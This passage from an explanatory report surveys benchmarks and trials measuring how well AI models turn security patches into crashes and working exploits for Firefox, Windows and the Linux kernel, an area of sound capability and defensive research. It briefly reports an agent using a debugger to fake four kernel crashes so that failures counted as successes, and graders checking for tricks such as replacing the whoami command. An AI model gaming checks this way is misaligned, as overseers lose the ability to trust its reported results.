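| 0 | The source code from before the fix | 3.5% |
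| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a stack trace from a crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the patch and the fixed source code | 17.1% |

A stack trace lists the functions that were running when a program crashed, often with file names and line numbers. At level 0 the agent may look for any vulnerability, but it scores only if it happens to trigger the right one.

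Each addition helped, and together they made GPT-4.1 almost five times as likely to succeed. The description helped most, although its median length is only 24 words. GPT-4.1 had probably not memorised the answers, since its success rate at level 0 was also 3.5% (five of 142) on flaws that became public after its training data ended.

Wang and colleagues designed level 3 to represent an attacker who starts from a patch, but it also gives the agent a stack trace and a description of the flaw. The stack trace comes from running a working PoC, which is what the attacker is trying to make. It shows the route from the program's input to the crash, which an attacker with only the patch must work out. The descriptions are also better than average because the benchmark's makers left out flaws whose fixes came with too little explanation. An agent given only a silent patch would therefore probably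 have scored below 17.1%.

The levels also do not show how much the patch would help by itself, because the agent received it only in addition to a description that identified the mistake and a stack trace that pointed to the lines involved. Adding the patch still raised the score by four percentage points, and it might have added more if the agent had known nothing else.

Even at level 3, when it knew where the flaw was and what the developers had changed, GPT-4.1 failed on about 83% of the flaws. Most of the difficulty must therefore have come from something else, and the level 1 scores suggest that much of it came from building the input. At level 1, the agent succeeded 43.5% of the time when the benchmark's own PoC was shorter than 10 bytes, but only about 5% or 6% of the time when it was between 100 and 100,000 bytes. Almost two-thirds of the tasks have a PoC longer than 100 bytes. A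 long input usually means that the program does a lot of checking and decoding before it reaches the flaw, and the agent's input has to get through all of it.

Some failures had more to do with the agent's habits. It had at most 100 steps per task and sometimes used them all on unproductive attempts. It also stopped to ask the user for information it could have found in the code, and printed files so large that they pushed everything else out of the model's context window.

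Improving the attacker raised the score at least as much as giving it more information did. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 in four different agents at level 1. Each reproduced between 7.2% and 9.4% of the flaws, but not the same ones, and together they reproduced 18.4%, slightly more than one agent did with the stack trace and the patch. When the researchers let GPT-5 reason for longer, still with only the description, its score on a sample of 300 tasks rose from 7.7% to 22%.

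The score at level 0 also understates what an attacker could find without help, because a crash from some other flaw doesn't count. Wang and colleagues tested this by having agents look for any flaw in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 found 22 new vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found seven. These projects contain 1,748 separate programs that the agents could attack, so they still rarely found a new flaw in any given program.

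These scores are out of date, and the best models now pass most of Level 1, which was once the hardest public test of its kind. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst, traces the record from 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and reports that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models score lower, but still far above 17.9%. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reproduced 54.5% of the flaws, and 63.2% after further training.

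A model that reproduces 83% of the flaws from a short description could gain at most 17 percentage points from a stack trace and a patch. The real limit may be lower, because depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as a description that did not match the patch. Current models can therefore reproduce most flaws of this kind once they know roughly where to look.

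It is harder to say whether they still need the description, because developers mostly publish level 1 scores. Without level 0 scores for the same models, nobody can work out how much the description helps. The group behind CyberGym has also released CyberGym-E2E, a set of 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch. It should test unaided search better than level 1 does. The company depthfirst argues for moving to such tests, but it has been building one of its own.

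### Starting from a Linux kernel patch

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the patch, which CyberGym adds last, after the description and the stack trace. Its system, K-REPRO, takes the identifier of a fix to the Linux kernel, builds the kernel as it was just before the fix, and starts it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that an AI agent can crash and restart as often as needed. The agent's task is to produce a PoC. It can read the kernel's source code, run its own programs on the virtual machine and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger, but it is not allowed to search the internet.

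Pu and colleagues used 100 flaws that people had already exploited for rewards in Google's kernelCTF programme, so an exploit existed for each one. The agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 56% of the flaws in a single run. Successful runs took about 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. Failed runs took longer and cost more, so an attacker would have paid about $7 for each flaw reproduced. The researchers cite earlier work showing that a kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach the distributions, which would give an attacker time for many runs.

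Repeating the experiment helped only a little. A second run reproduced 52% of the flaws, and the two runs together reproduced 63%. If the runs had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 79%. A third attempt at the remaining flaws reproduced one more, bringing the total to 64%, and further attempts reproduced none. As in Glazunov and Brand's tests, more attempts stopped helping once the agent had solved the flaws it could solve.

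K-REPRO used a simpler success check than CyberGym, counting any kernel crash as a success. Pu and colleagues therefore read the records of successful runs to confirm that the crashes came from the right flaw. They also found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, and counted these as failures. For the later runs, they relied on an automatic check for the same kind of cheating.

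### How much the commit message helps

Each Linux patch comes with a commit message, in which a developer explains the change. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the changed code, the agent's score fell from 56% to 39%. The score of a weaker set-up, GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium reasoning setting, fell from 47% to 36%.

This drop is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The stronger model's two runs with the messages had different results on 18 flaws, with the agent succeeding on 11 only in the first run and on seven only in the second. Without the messages, the agent failed on 23 flaws it had succeeded on in the first run and succeeded on six it had failed on.

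Most of the loss came from the 79 of 100 cases in which the message indicated that something could go wrong but did not explain how to trigger it. Removing the message lowered the agent's score on these cases by 19 percentage points. Another eight messages gave concrete steps for triggering the flaw, and removing them lowered the score on those cases by 25 points, or two of the eight flaws. The remaining 13 messages did not indicate that there was a flaw to trigger, and the agent reproduced six of those 13 flaws with or without the message.

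The agent still reproduced nearly half of the vulnerabilities in the last group, where the message left out the flaw, as in a silent fix. However, it was told in advance that each change fixed a vulnerability, which the detection models in the previous section had to predict.

Information affected the agent's score more than tools did. Removing the debugger lowered the score by one percentage point. Removing the command-line programs that control particular parts of the kernel lowered it by ten points, which could be due to chance. The agent made up for the missing programs by reading more of the source code and writing its own code to do the same job.

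### Failures after finding the right code

The agent in K-REPRO already knew which lines the fix had changed, and it seldom had trouble getting the kernel to run the code it was targeting. It set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at chosen places in the code, in 62 of the 100 cases. The kernel reached at least one breakpoint in 59 of those, including all 29 failed cases in which the agent used them. The agent chose the places itself, so some may have been the wrong ones.

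More often, the agent misunderstood the flaw. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that no version of the agent had reproduced and for which they had a human expert's account. In eight cases, the agent's explanation of the cause was wrong or incomplete. In two, it could not get the timing right, and the other three failed because of differences in the test environment.

In one case, the patch misled the agent. The flaw was in the part of the kernel that filters network traffic, which keeps its rules in linked structures called sets and chains. The fix changed how the kernel handled sets, and the commit message also mentioned sets. The agent concluded that the kernel was using a set after freeing it, and kept trying to trigger that. The real exploit damaged a chain. Neither the message nor the changed code mentioned chains, so the agent would have had to trace the connection through code that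 the patch did not touch.

A patch shows where the developers chose to prevent the problem, which may be some distance from where the damage occurs. In the GraphicsMagick example, the two were a few lines apart. In a program as large and interconnected as the Linux kernel, an attacker can know exactly which lines changed and still not understand what goes wrong without the change.

The agent had the patch in every case, but some kinds of flaw were much harder to reproduce than others. It reproduced only 29% of race conditions, which depend on two operations happening at nearly the same moment, compared with 65% of other flaws. Among the other flaws, it reproduced 13 of the 15 that involved reading or writing past the end of an area of memory, but only 36 of the 60 that involved using or freeing memory the kernel had already freed. Flaws of this second kind require the agent to track an object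 through several operations. The success rate did not differ significantly between flaws made public before and after the model's training data ended.

Attackers can get very different amounts of use out of the same patch, depending on their tools. SyzDirect, an older tool, is a fuzzer that steers its inputs towards the code that a patch changed. In its creators' own tests, it reproduced 42 of 100 kernel flaws and took almost 12 hours per success on average. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of these flaws, and the AI agent K-REPRO reproduced 57 of them in an average of 17 minutes each. The success rates are not exactly comparable because the sets of flaws differ slightly, but SyzDirect had the advantage of ten attempts per flaw. Both systems were directed to the patched code, and the agent was much faster at working out how to reach it and trigger the flaw.

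K-REPRO has no condition in which the agent searches the kernel without a patch, so it measures what the commit message adds to the changed code, but not how much the changed code helps compared with having no patch.

### Hints about where to look on a website

On websites, finding the right place to attack can be most of the work. BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for, varies how detailed its hints are, so the task ranges from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specific one.

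*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) used a similar scale for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. Most were real, but the researchers planted 36 in parts of the applications that take some exploring to reach. At the first level, the agent received only the application's address. At the next, it also learned which of the application's pages and other addresses were vulnerable, and at the last, it also learned the type of each vulnerability.

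OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models tested, found and exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities when given only the application's address and 33.0% when given all the hints. For most of the models, the list of vulnerable addresses helped much more than the types of vulnerability. The list raised one model's score by almost 22 percentage points.

The failures without hints support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two steps (such as clicks or forms) from the application's front page, but only 11% of those six steps away. Agents tended to stay on the pages that were easiest to reach. Most explored by requesting one page after another, and only GPT-5.5 made noticeable use of a tool that automatically searches for hidden pages.

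These scores look very low beside CVE-Bench, where GPT-5.5 reached 93.1% without any description, according to *DoGNAVY-Exploit*. Much of the difference probably comes from how the benchmarks score success. In CVE-Bench, the agent needs one successful attack on each application. In AGENTCYBERRANGE, each application has about seven listed vulnerabilities on average, and the agent has to find all of them within 150 steps to get full marks. An intruder needs only one vulnerability to break into a website, so the CVE-Bench score is more relevant to attackers. The AGENTCYBERRANGE score is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether an agent would find all of its flaws.

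Repeated attempts were again almost as useful as hints. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs, compared with an average of 16.1% per run. But even when told the page and the type of flaw, it failed on two-thirds of the vulnerabilities. It still had to find the vulnerable input on the page and build a working attack, which was often too difficult.

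Liu and colleagues also tested what agents could do after breaking into a network. A map of the network was of limited help to several models, because it showed where the other machines were but not which ones the agent could break into. Hints about specific weaknesses were more useful, raising GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

### How much the location is worth

No experiment found an advantage as large as the factor of 18 in the invented example. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the description made GPT-4 about 13 times as likely to succeed, but that figure is based on a single success without the description. GPT-4.1 was 2.7 times as likely to succeed with CyberGym's descriptions, and GPT-5.5 was about twice as likely with the hints in AGENTCYBERRANGE. For GLM-5.2 on CVE-Bench, the factor ranged from 1.7 in the simplest set-up to almost exactly 1 in the best one.

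The factors measure slightly different things. Descriptions and hints often reveal the type of flaw as well as its location, and sometimes how to trigger it. CyberGym and AGENTCYBERRANGE give no credit for an unlisted flaw, so their factors apply best to an attacker who wants one particular flaw, perhaps because many machines have it.

How much the information helps also depends on the attacker's ability. Agents of middling ability gained the most, because they could carry out an attack but had trouble finding a place to start. The weakest models gained little because they could not exploit a flaw even when given a description of it. This was true of every model except GPT-4 in the tests by Fang and colleagues, and largely true of GPT-4o on CVE-Bench. The strongest set-up on CVE-Bench gained little because it could find a way to attack without the information.

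Finding the flaw was therefore not the main obstacle for two groups of agents. GPT-4.1 on CyberGym and GPT-5.1 Codex Max on the Linux kernel had the flaw's location but often failed to trigger it. The best agents on CVE-Bench hardly needed that information, at least for web applications of that size. A patch is worth less to both kinds of attacker than the argument in the last section suggests.

The comparison that would settle the matter for current models is still missing. It would give one of the best 2026 models the same large programs twice, once with only the patch and once with no information about any flaw, and count every flaw the model exploited, whether or not the patch fixed it.

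## Timed trials on Firefox and Windows patches

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models recent security patches for the Firefox browser and the Windows kernel, and measured how long each model took to trigger the patched flaws and then to exploit them. The experiments in the last section had either stopped at a crash or given the agent a description or hints instead of a patch. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws, each in less than a day.

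### Firefox, with source code

All 18 fixes were for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Attackers most often break into browsers through the JavaScript engine. Fifteen fixes reached users with Firefox 148 in February 2026, and the other three with Firefox 149 in March.

For each flaw, the model received:

- the lines of code that the fix had changed
- the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating
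- two ready-made copies of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release that contained it, both with sanitizers.

The model worked in a Linux container with a command line and a text editor, but no internet access. It did not get Mozilla's advisory or anything from the restricted bug report, including the input the finder had used to demonstrate the flaw. The researchers also removed the test the maintainers had written to check the fix. Such a test can be close to a PoC, so leaving it in could have made the task much easier.

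An automatic grader ran each PoC on both copies of the engine and applied the same rule as CyberGym. Each of the six models had three trials per flaw, with a limit of three million tokens per trial. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. Its first PoC took about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, triggered 11 and took about twice as long to do so as Mythos Preview took for its first 13. The older Opus 4.5 triggered only two. Mythos Preview had no speed advantage on the easiest flaw. Opus 4.8 produced the fastest PoC of all, in eight minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*.

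A model that triggers a flaw in one of three trials may just have been lucky, so Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 trials on each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. A model with a real success rate below 94% would succeed in all 50 trials less than one time in 20, so for those seven flaws an attacker with Mythos Preview would hardly ever need a second attempt.

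The exploit trials started from PoCs that had already worked. The models again had three trials per flaw and three million tokens per trial. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code cannot normally open, which showed that the attacker's own machine code had run. It also had to fail on the patched engine.

Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 exploited two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the other two models exploited none.

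For each flaw, the researchers added the model's fastest PoC time to its fastest exploit time, and the longest of these sums was about 12 hours. To match that figure, an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once rather than one after another. That would once have taken a team of specialists, but an attacker using AI can start more agents.

### Windows, without source code

The Windows trials used 21 kernel flaws from January and February 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account gain greater rights on the same computer. Xiao and colleagues chose this type because success is easy to check. The command `whoami` prints the name of the current account, and after a successful attack it prints SYSTEM, the account with full control of the machine.

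The researchers tried to give the models only what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the compiled files from before and after the fix, Microsoft's public list of function names, and the short advisory for each flaw. They also ran two standard tools in advance, one to decompile the old file and one to list the functions that differed between the two versions.

The agent could test its ideas on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows Server 2025. Scripts compiled the agent's program, ran it from an ordinary account and reported whether and how the kernel had crashed. The researchers had set up the machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory error, much as sanitizers do.

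For the final result, a grader recompiled each program and ran it on a fresh virtual machine. An AI model then read the agent's records and reran the exploit. It looked for tricks such as replacing the `whoami` command and checked that the attack used the assigned flaw. These precautions were sensible because the agent in K-REPRO had faked four kernel crashes.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash came after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine, which it did with eight flaws at a cost of about $15,700. Opus 4.8 came close in several trials. It found the kernel's location in memory and could read and write the kernel's memory, but it never combined these steps into a complete attack.

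Each exploit therefore cost nearly $2,000, about 16 times as much as triggering each flaw. SecurityWeek reports that all eight exploits were finished within 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives about 5.7 hours for the longest. The lower figure may refer to the crashes instead, the last of which came within six hours.

### Success at each stage

The eight exploits in each half of the June 2026 study belong to eight separate vulnerabilities, because Xiao and colleagues plotted one time for each vulnerability, taken from its fastest successful trials. This matters when turning the counts into rates, since many successful attacks can rest on very few flaws. In an earlier Anthropic test, Mythos Preview gained full code execution in 72.4% of 250 trials on crashes in Firefox 147. *Firefox 147*, a summary of that test, also includes separate results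 with the top two bugs removed.

| Target and model | Flaws triggered | Triggered flaws exploited | Exploited, out of all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 44% |
| Firefox, Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 11% |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 (86%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 38% |
| Windows, Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0% |

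An agent has to find a flaw before it can trigger it deliberately, so Mythos Preview must have located at least 78% of the Firefox flaws and 86% of the Windows flaws. Given a patch, it had little trouble finding the flaw, even in compiled code. The agent in *Patch2Vuln* did much worse, finding the right part of the code in only half of the genuine updates. The Windows agents had advantages that may explain some of the difference, including Microsoft's advisory and a machine for testing each guess.

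The best models also had little trouble triggering the flaws. Mythos Preview did slightly better on Windows than on Firefox. The flaws were of different kinds, and the samples were so small that chance could easily explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that compiled code is easier to attack.

Exploiting flaws separated the models much more clearly than triggering them did. On Firefox, Mythos Preview triggered about a quarter more flaws than Opus 4.8 but exploited four times as many. On Windows, Opus 4.8 could crash the kernel with 15 flaws but could not use any of them to take control. A test that ends at the crash, such as CyberGym or K-REPRO, would have made the two models look much more alike.

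In the invented example earlier, an attacker with a source patch succeeded 10.8% of the time. Opus 4.8 happened to do about as well on Firefox, and Mythos Preview succeeded four times as often. Mythos Preview's real ability may be higher, because nobody knows how many of these flaws are exploitable. K-REPRO used only flaws that people had already exploited, but Xiao and colleagues used recent patches without that guarantee. If four of the ten Windows flaws that Mythos Preview triggered but failed to exploit were unexploitable, its success rate on the rest would be 8 of 14, the same as on Firefox.

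The study does not show how much the patch itself helped, since the models never had to attack the same software without one.

### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

In its advisories, Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 flaws in the study "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but only five of the other seven, so a low rating did not mean that a flaw was hard to trigger.

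This is not quite a fair test, because the ratings concern exploitation rather than crashes. Xiao and colleagues mention one privilege escalation that used a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", but the counts imply there were others. Mythos Preview triggered only five of the seven higher-rated flaws, so if it exploited only flaws it had also triggered, at least three of its eight exploits used flaws with one of the two lower ratings.

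Even so, the ratings could help defenders decide what to patch first. In the case most favourable to Microsoft, Mythos Preview exploited five of the seven higher-rated flaws (71%) and three of the 14 lower-rated ones (21%). But a one-in-five chance of a working exploit within a day is too high to justify delaying an update. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft has calibrated its ratings to human researchers and may need to revise them as models like Mythos Preview become widely available.

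### Exploits against the update schedule

The study compares these times with how long fixes take to reach users, which for Firefox was a median of 19 days. If Mythos Preview had started work when Mozilla published the fix for the flaw it exploited fastest, it would have had a working exploit within an hour, 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. The slowest of the eight took about 12 hours.

For Windows, attackers and defenders both start when Microsoft releases the update. Xiao and colleagues based their timetable on Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, which they consider one of the faster ways to install them. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and does not force a restart until day 11. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those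 devices received the update.

This conclusion would hold even if every exploit had taken ten times as long. The slowest Firefox exploit would then have taken five days and been ready two weeks before the typical release. The slowest Windows exploit would have taken seven and a half days, by SecurityWeek's longer figure, and would still have been ready before the forced restart.

A bigger problem with the comparison to Firefox's 19 days is that the models were told that each change was a security fix and how serious Mozilla considered it. An attacker watching Mozilla's public code would first have to find the security fixes, which would add time and cost. An attacker who waits for Mozilla to announce the flaws can skip that step, but by then the fix is already on its way to users.

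Windows attackers don't face this difficulty because Microsoft announces the flaws on the day it ships the fixes. The Windows times are therefore better evidence of a real threat, although the technical work was harder.

### How close the trials came to real attacks

The Firefox trials ran SpiderMonkey as a standalone program, which made the exploits easier to check. Someone attacking Firefox users would usually need a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the AI model Mythos Preview had combined four vulnerabilities in an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

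OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar timed trial of a later model, released that September. GPT-6 Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and break out of its sandbox, and it could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It succeeded after 29 hours on a build that lacked some of the usual mitigations, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The model had less success in outside testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it took over the JavaScript engine of a common browser with the sandbox switched off, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An attack on a complete browser is possible, but it probably takes considerably longer than the June 2026 times suggest.

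The Windows trials ran on a complete operating system, so this objection does not apply to them. But the agent started with an account on the machine, which a real intruder would first have to get.

The published times are also the fastest of three trials, so an attacker who made only one attempt would usually wait longer and sometimes fail. But most attackers could run three attempts at once and would care only about the first to succeed. The 50-trial test showed that Mythos Preview's PoCs did not depend on luck for seven of the Firefox flaws. That test did not cover exploits, which may be less consistent.

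Anthropic's researchers did some of the attacker's work in advance, such as preparing both versions of each program and decompiling the Windows files. This hardly affects the times, because the decompiler and the comparison tool took about two hours for all the Windows files together, and an attacker could reuse most of the remaining set-up the following month. The preparation matters more for the researchers' claim that a lone operator could now do this "with no specialized expertise". People with expert knowledge of exploits built the test machines and the scripts that told the agent whether an attempt had worked. The trials show that the model needs little help once these exist, but they don't show that a beginner could build them.

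The researchers had to use past patches to avoid producing attacks on up-to-date software. For Firefox, they kept only flaws whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. With old flaws, a model may reproduce someone else's exploit from its training data. Axios reports that the flaws became public after the models' training data ended, and the agents had no internet access, so they are unlikely to have copied an exploit.

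Anthropic also turned off the safeguards that normally stop its public models from helping with attacks, so the results for those models show what someone could do after getting around the safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI has similar restrictions, and according to its *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch version of that model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Safeguards don't protect against models that anyone can download and modify, and Axios says that some of these were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos Preview. In the June trials, though, Mythos Preview stood out most at exploiting bugs, which is a separate task from finding them.

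Finally, Anthropic sells the models it was testing, so it may benefit from impressive results. An outside assessment supports the most important result, the gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models, but not the times or costs. Epoch AI, a research group that combines scores from many cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It added that the difference had not shown up on some older benchmarks because the leading models were already close to full marks. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trials with the same patches.

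### Later models

The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI started with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 such flaws. The agent receives the patch, the source code, a short description of the flaw and both versions of the program, but no proof of concept. Anthropic's models had somewhat less to work with for Firefox, because they got no description.

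GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in its training data and cited one task as an example. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was assigned, then recalled a 2024 flaw that was also present in that old version of V8 and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The targets included official Chrome releases as well as V8. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in running its own code 39.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time, or 11.5% with a looser limit on the number of steps. OpenAI notes that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

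The 39.0% must be an average over repeated attempts, because no whole number of flaws out of 20 gives that percentage. If each flaw counted equally, GPT-6 Astra must have exploited eight or more of the 20 at least once. Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 in Firefox. Both companies' models could therefore exploit a substantial share of recent browser-engine flaws when they had the patch. The two trials used different browsers, flaws and rules, so their results can't show which model is better.

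The fall from 100% to 39.0% is also a reason for caution about benchmarks made from old flaws. Memorisation may explain much of the fall, but the scoring also differed, so the gap does not measure memorisation alone. ExploitBench takes the best result from five attempts and gives partial credit for intermediate steps.

During the new test, GPT-6 Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. So an attack that starts from a patch may also need flaws that the patch doesn't reveal, and a model that can find them will get more out of the same patch.

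Another benchmark, ExploitGym, isolates the step from PoC to exploit. It contains 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives the agent a working PoC for each. The agent has to run its own code on a remote target and retrieve a flag, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. The scores are:

| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% |
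| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |

These rates are lower than Mythos Preview's 57% on Firefox and 44% on Windows for the same step, but the targets differ, and Mythos Preview worked mostly from flaws it had triggered itself, which may have been easier. ExploitGym covers hundreds of flaws rather than a few dozen, so it is stronger evidence that the best models still fail at this step more often than not.

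Anthropic's models have also improved since June. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better still at finding vulnerabilities.

Compiled code is now even less of a barrier than it was in the Windows trials. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 compiled programs that an agent has to understand without the source code. The benchmark's makers wrote the software privately, so a model cannot have seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

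## What remains hard once the vulnerability is known

In the June 2026 trials, Claude Mythos Preview triggered most of the patched flaws but exploited only half of those it triggered. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, both published a month earlier, test exploitation in more detail. Both use real software and a success check much like a CTF flag. Google had already been paying people to exploit known flaws in this way for several years.

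### Google's rewards for captured flags

In November 2021, Google offered researchers $31,337 for taking over a Linux system in its lab through a flaw that already had a patch, and $50,337 if the flaw had no patch or the attack used a new technique (Vela, *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes*, 2021). The scheme grew into kernelCTF. In October 2023, Google added v8CTF, which covers Chrome's V8 engine. Both programmes accept n-days (Google, *Expanding our exploit reward program to Chrome and Cloud*, 2023).

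Google hides the flag on its own servers, which run the real software. It doesn't plant a flaw, so participants need a real vulnerability. They may use an n-day that somebody else found, as long as Google's version still contains it. An n-day attacker is in the same position during the patch gap.

The kernelCTF rewards give an idea of which parts of the work Google values. When its main target ran version 6.1 of the Linux kernel, Google paid $21,337 for a flag and offered three bonuses:

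- $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs
- $20,000 if it did not need user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary accounts access to more of the kernel's code
- $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day.

An n-day exploit could earn up to $51,337, 72% of the maximum. Google replaced the target kernel every two to four weeks, which left little time to turn a published fix into an exploit. It also ran a second kernel with experimental mitigations, which it updated much less often so that participants would have more n-days to use against the mitigations.

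v8CTF offered $10,000 for each valid exploit. The exploit had to finish in under five minutes on average and succeed at least 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*. KAIST's *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* describes the second valid submission, which used an already known flaw, CVE-2023-6702.

So an n-day attack can literally be a CTF task. But participants in Google's programmes also have to do three things that many CTF tasks don't require: get past current mitigations, make the exploit reliable, and choose a flaw with no guarantee that it is exploitable.

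### Exploits from a working proof of concept

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. (The ExploitGym scores in the last section are for a smaller set of 869.) For each flaw, the agent received a PoC, a short description, the source code and the compiled program. It did not receive the patch by default, but an agent with a working PoC is already further along than an attacker who has only the patch.

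In the main test, the researchers switched off the mitigations and gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. None of the other four models exploited more than 15. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $260 per exploited flaw when failed attempts are included.

Two models also had runs of up to six hours, and only the stronger one benefited from the extra time. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well after two hours. The longer runs raised the number of flaws that at least one model had exploited from 190 to 239.

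Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, scored 48.5%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.1 exploited only four flaws in the original test, but its successor, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each, according to Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026).

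### The effect of mitigations

Wang and colleagues then turned on the mitigations and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved. All the targets used random memory addresses. The ordinary programs also had stack canaries, secret values that let a program detect when someone has overwritten nearby memory. V8 had its heap sandbox, which confines the objects created by a web page to one region of memory. The browser's own sandbox is separate and limits what the whole process can do. On Linux, the researchers blocked user namespaces, the feature that kernelCTF participants earned $20,000 for avoiding.

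| Flaws exploited, without → with mitigations | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. The four weaker models had 38 successes between them and lost them all.

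Some of this loss would have happened anyway, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the next time. In the Linux kernel experiment described earlier, the K-REPRO agent reproduced 56 flaws in its first run but only 45 of those in its second. If success at exploitation varies as much between runs, Mythos Preview would have lost about a fifth of its successes in a repeat run without mitigations. It lost 71%, so the mitigations probably caused most of the loss.

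With mitigations on, Mythos Preview's 45 exploits amount to 5% of the full benchmark. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers did not repeat the tasks the model failed the first time.

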